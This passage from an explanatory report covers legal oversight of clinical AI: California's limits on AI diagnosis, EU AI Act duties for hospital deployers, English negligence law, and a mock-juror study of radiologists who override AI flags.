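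The one firm prohibition in the law is on using AI to perform independently any clinical function reserved for a licensed professional. The Medical Board of California takes the view that AI may not diagnose or treat patients, since only a licensed human may practise medicine. If telling a patient that he has diabetic retinopathy is a diagnosis, a clinic that uses autonomous eye screening may need a professional to approve each result, even if the FDA has authorised the system to work without one. If the result is only a reason to refer him to a specialist, the clinic may be able to continue without that approval. A professional who is asked to approve results but cannot read retinal photographs could be blamed for errors without having any real control over them.

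Professional boards and other regulators enforce these duties. The summary mentions no new right for patients to sue, but a harmed patient may still try to use a breach as evidence of negligence.

### Hospitals under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the *deployer*. Hospitals are normally deployers, as are doctors who run their own practices. Most clinical AI counts as high-risk because medical device law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

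Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Understanding capacities and limits is close to what tracing requires, and does not involve following the model's computation. Qazi's trial of trained physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias helps less than one might expect.

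Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where the hospital controls them. If there is reason to think the system presents a risk, the hospital must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. These duties resemble the work of a good governance committee, but with important omissions. The article does not expressly require the hospital to test the model on its own patients or to give the overseer enough time. "Support" could include time, but a hospital short of radiologists may read it more narrowly.

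These duties do not yet apply to medical AI. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices. A hospital with a triage tool that is also a medical device should therefore not assume that it has until 2028.

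A separate reform could remove these duties. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to device law that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law, but that law mainly regulates manufacturers, so the hospital's duties under Article 26 would be the hardest to replace. If legislators adopt the change without replacing them, Europe could have much weaker rules for how hospitals provide oversight than for how manufacturers design it.

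The Act gives patients little direct protection. It requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and gives them a right to an explanation of the decision, but only for the uses it lists separately. A patient whose X-ray was ranked low by an ordinary imaging device would have to rely on other law to close the moral accountability gap.

The Act also gives patients no compensation. Regulators can fine a hospital that breaks it, but an injured patient has to claim against the supplier under the Product Liability Directive or against the hospital under her country's negligence law. Negligence law still places much of the liability on clinicians.

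### Clinicians and the law of negligence

A doctor is negligent if she fails to provide the care a reasonable doctor would have provided and the failure injures her patient. California law compares her with reasonably careful physicians in similar circumstances. This standard changes with medical practice, so a doctor who follows a tool's strange advice looks reckless while few doctors use the tool, but has to explain rejecting its advice once most of them do.

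In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on how ordinary English law applies to AI harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), concludes that existing law can largely cope, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is not binding, though courts may find it persuasive.

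5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published* notes that the legal statement covers possible negligence in *not* using AI. A doctor could therefore face criticism for following a model, overriding it or leaving it switched off. Such criticism is fair if her hospital tells her how well the model works, because each choice can be careless.

The final statement also says more than the draft about *non-delegable duties*, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An organisation cannot escape these duties of care by giving the work to someone else. A hospital that sends its scans to an outside company may therefore be liable for a careless radiologist there. The hospital's liability is less clear when it uses software instead, since software cannot be careless. A patient might have to show that somebody who built, chose or monitored the software was careless.

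English law may be able to deal with these cases, as the statement says, but it could still fail to place liability where control lies. Proof is one obstacle. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, has said it needs to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. The EU's presumptions help with this for defective products. An English patient who has to prove negligence may find it simpler to show that a doctor signed a report than to show which of a supplier's choices made the model fail.

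California considered a companion bill, AB 2575, that directly addressed the worry that clinicians become liability sinks. It would have stopped employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding a decision-support system or relying on one. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version would also have barred those who developed, chose or deployed a system from arguing in a lawsuit that a clinician's failure to override it was a *superseding cause*, a later event that ends their own liability. The clinician could still have been liable for her part.

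The governor vetoed AB 2575 on the day AB 1979 became law (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). AB 1979 requires Californian organisations to protect a clinician's ability to disagree, but she lacks AB 2575's specific protection against retaliation when she does. A hospital that wants to comply with AB 1979 in substance could adopt that protection itself.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrides AI

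An experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 suggests how much the way work is arranged can affect a doctor's liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acted as jurors in an imaginary case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and doctors order a brain scan to look for bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

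The researchers randomly varied how the radiologist read the scan. In one version, she read it once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion. Nearly 75% of jurors found that she had breached her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-percentage-point difference is roughly 11 to 33 points.

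Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading. The percentages work out to about 40%, still a large effect.

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Jurors may reasonably have taken the extra reading as a sign of care. The extra reading also fits the advice that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the AI's. This safeguard for patients may also protect the doctor, although the experiment did not test whether reading twice catches more bleeds. Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that radiologists would have to spend more time reading in exchange for less liability.

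The participants read a short description instead of hearing experts argue for days as jurors would, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. The difference between the two versions is more informative than either percentage alone.

### Why liability can push clinicians towards the AI

Even after two readings, more than half of the jurors found against the radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which found that a radiologist's defence was hurt when an AI detected what she had missed. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept an AI flag she believes is wrong.

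Suppose an AI flags 100 scans on which she sees no bleed, and 10 of these patients do have one. If she overrides every flag, she misses all 10 bleeds. If all 10 cases went to trial and were decided as in the experiment, she would lose seven or eight after single readings and about five after double readings. If she accepts every flag, she misses none, but 90 patients without a bleed may wait for t-PA or never receive it. Some will be more disabled as a result. Their families will probably blame the stroke, so few are likely to sue.

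Her safest course is therefore to follow the AI, even if overriding some flags would be better for patients overall. The experiments did not test how jurors treat a radiologist who accepts a false flag and delays treatment, so they do not show that she would escape liability, but she could at least say she had followed the warning. Doctors faced a similar imbalance with high NarxCare scores.

The threat of a lawsuit can defeat the purpose of case review. A hospital asks a radiologist to review an AI's flags because she may know better than the AI, but the threat discourages her from acting on her own judgment.

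Her moral position may differ from her legal one. If nine in ten such flags are false and she read the scan carefully, she may have had good reason to override this one. She would be answerable to the patient without necessarily deserving blame, but a jury sees only the case in which the flag was right. If her hospital's software always shows the flag first, she could not read the scan unaided beforehand, a practice that jurors judged more leniently. The manager who chose that setting raised her legal risk without consulting her.

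Jurors respond to evidence about how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier experiment, half sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a bleed. That fell to a third when the researchers told jurors the AI's *false omission rate*, the share of its negative results that are wrong. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors were also less likely to side with the patient when told the share of the AI's flags that are wrong. A radiologist can use such figures in her defence only if someone has collected them, and a figure from her own hospital would be more relevant than the supplier's.
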